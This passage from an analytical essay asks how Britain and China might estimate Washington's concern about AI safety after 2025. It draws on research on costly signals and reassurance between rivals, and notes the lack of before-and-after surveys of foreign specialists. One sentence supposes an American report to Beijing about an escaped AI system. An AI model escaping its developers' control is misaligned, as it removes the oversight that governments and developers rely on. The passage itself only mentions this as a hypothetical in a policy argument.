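If the ally thinks, again purely for illustration, that there is a 44% chance that the present government would make real sacrifices, and a 50% chance that its successor would then continue to do so, the chance that the policy survives the next change of president is 22%. The 44% figure is enough for the British institute to decide whether to share a testing method with American colleagues this year, but a Chinese negotiator considering a ten-year agreement needs the 22% figure, so the two could reasonably act differently even if they agreed completely about Trump.

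Nothing the US government did in 2026 raised the lower figure much. Trump acted by executive order, letter and voluntary agreement, all of which a successor could abandon as easily as he abandoned Biden's order. A later president could not repeal a statute alone, so passing the bill to establish the testing centre in law would be a small step towards policy that is harder to undo.

Patell and Guest add a second difficulty, the "power shift" problem. A government's behavior while others can constrain it may be a poor guide to its behavior once AI has made it much stronger, and costs that look large today could look trivial by then. They are worried about American aggression, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Outsiders most want to know what Washington would do if a dangerous system offered an enormous advantage, and voluntary tests on today's models take place under very different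 conditions.

### Research on reassurance between rivals

Nearly all of the large literature on showing good intentions to a distrustful rival is about war and arms. Much of it builds on the model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000). The model's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The usual example is cutting one's own weapons, a risk that a state planning to attack would be less likely to take.

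When Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment, they saw less cooperation than it predicted. The success of reassurance depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other at the start, and it worked least well for those who began with the least trust. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in Beijing, but the result suggests that the rival in the worked example may be harder to reassure than his 10% implies.

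*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. In Bayesian terms, people with different priors also used different likelihood ratios. The sceptical rival might dismiss the June 2026 order as electioneering and put the probability that an unconcerned government would issue it at 0.6 instead of 0.35. The rival's estimate would then end at 5% instead of 8%, while the ally's reached 44%. The experiments tested members of the public judging a foreign agreement. Professional analysts may be less prone to this polarisation, but they have more invested in their past judgements.

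Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than making threats believable. A country that plans to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it loudly, but even a well-meaning country must usually give something up to reassure a rival, such as weapons that also protect it against third parties. Sincere states therefore hold back, which makes them harder to distinguish from insincere ones. Similarly, a US government that feared catastrophe might still have refused to slow its own companies if it thought China would gain, so the absence of binding rules lowers the estimate by less than it first seems to.

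Promises don't help much here. Yoder cites experiments in which domestic audiences punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to an adversary than for failing to carry out a threat, or did not punish them at all. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi is such an assurance, and few American voters would mind if he dropped it.

More recent work gives some reason to look at domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic choices are often better than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they reveal something about a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, argues that domestic choices can shape a leader's reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy.

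DNA screening fits this idea well, since safer suppliers protect Americans whatever Beijing does. Compulsory tests for frontier developers are a poor fit as long as officials in Washington believe that any delay helps Chinese companies, because they then see the harm from testing as dependent on what China does next. Foreign observers looking for a revealing domestic signal should probably give more attention to how strictly the government enforces screening than most of them did in 2025.

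*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) also points to a risk for the channel on AI incidents. In its mathematical model of two rival states, a state makes sacrifices to reassure its rival only after something alarming has happened. Even a small chance that private messages between them leak can make those messages affect the states' public reputations and lock the two into lasting peace or conflict. An American report to Beijing about an escaped AI system would be a private reassurance of this kind, and a leak could have consequences that neither government planned.

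These works all concern whether one state means another harm. A government can be careful or careless about AI whether or not it is hostile, so their results apply to concern about catastrophe only by analogy. The analogy is closest for China, which has to judge both how hostile and how careful the US is, and weakest for Britain.

### The missing before-and-after study

A search found no survey or interview study that asked foreign specialists, both before and after the changes of 2025, how concerned they thought Washington was about AI safety, though one may exist. The polls of the general public asked instead about trust in American regulation, and they have no data from before 2025.

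The survey closest to this question is by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In April 2024 they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do society more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. The survey measured what future members of the Chinese elite thought of AI, not what they thought of Washington. The interviews behind the Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA were about how Chinese experts built their own institution.

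Filling the gap now would mean asking people what they thought in 2024, and people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. Chinese specialists would also have to decide how frank to be, and some may never have had a settled opinion. Logogram remarks that even prominent Chinese scientists who discuss AI risk sometimes seem not to have thought their views through in detail, and their views on how willing a foreign government is to make sacrifices for safety are likely to be vaguer still.

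A forecaster could judge the next change of policy better by asking the same specialists one concrete question every year, such as how likely the US government is to delay a leading American model because of a weapons risk. The answers would show whether a British official's estimate and a Chinese official's began as far apart as 50% and 10%.
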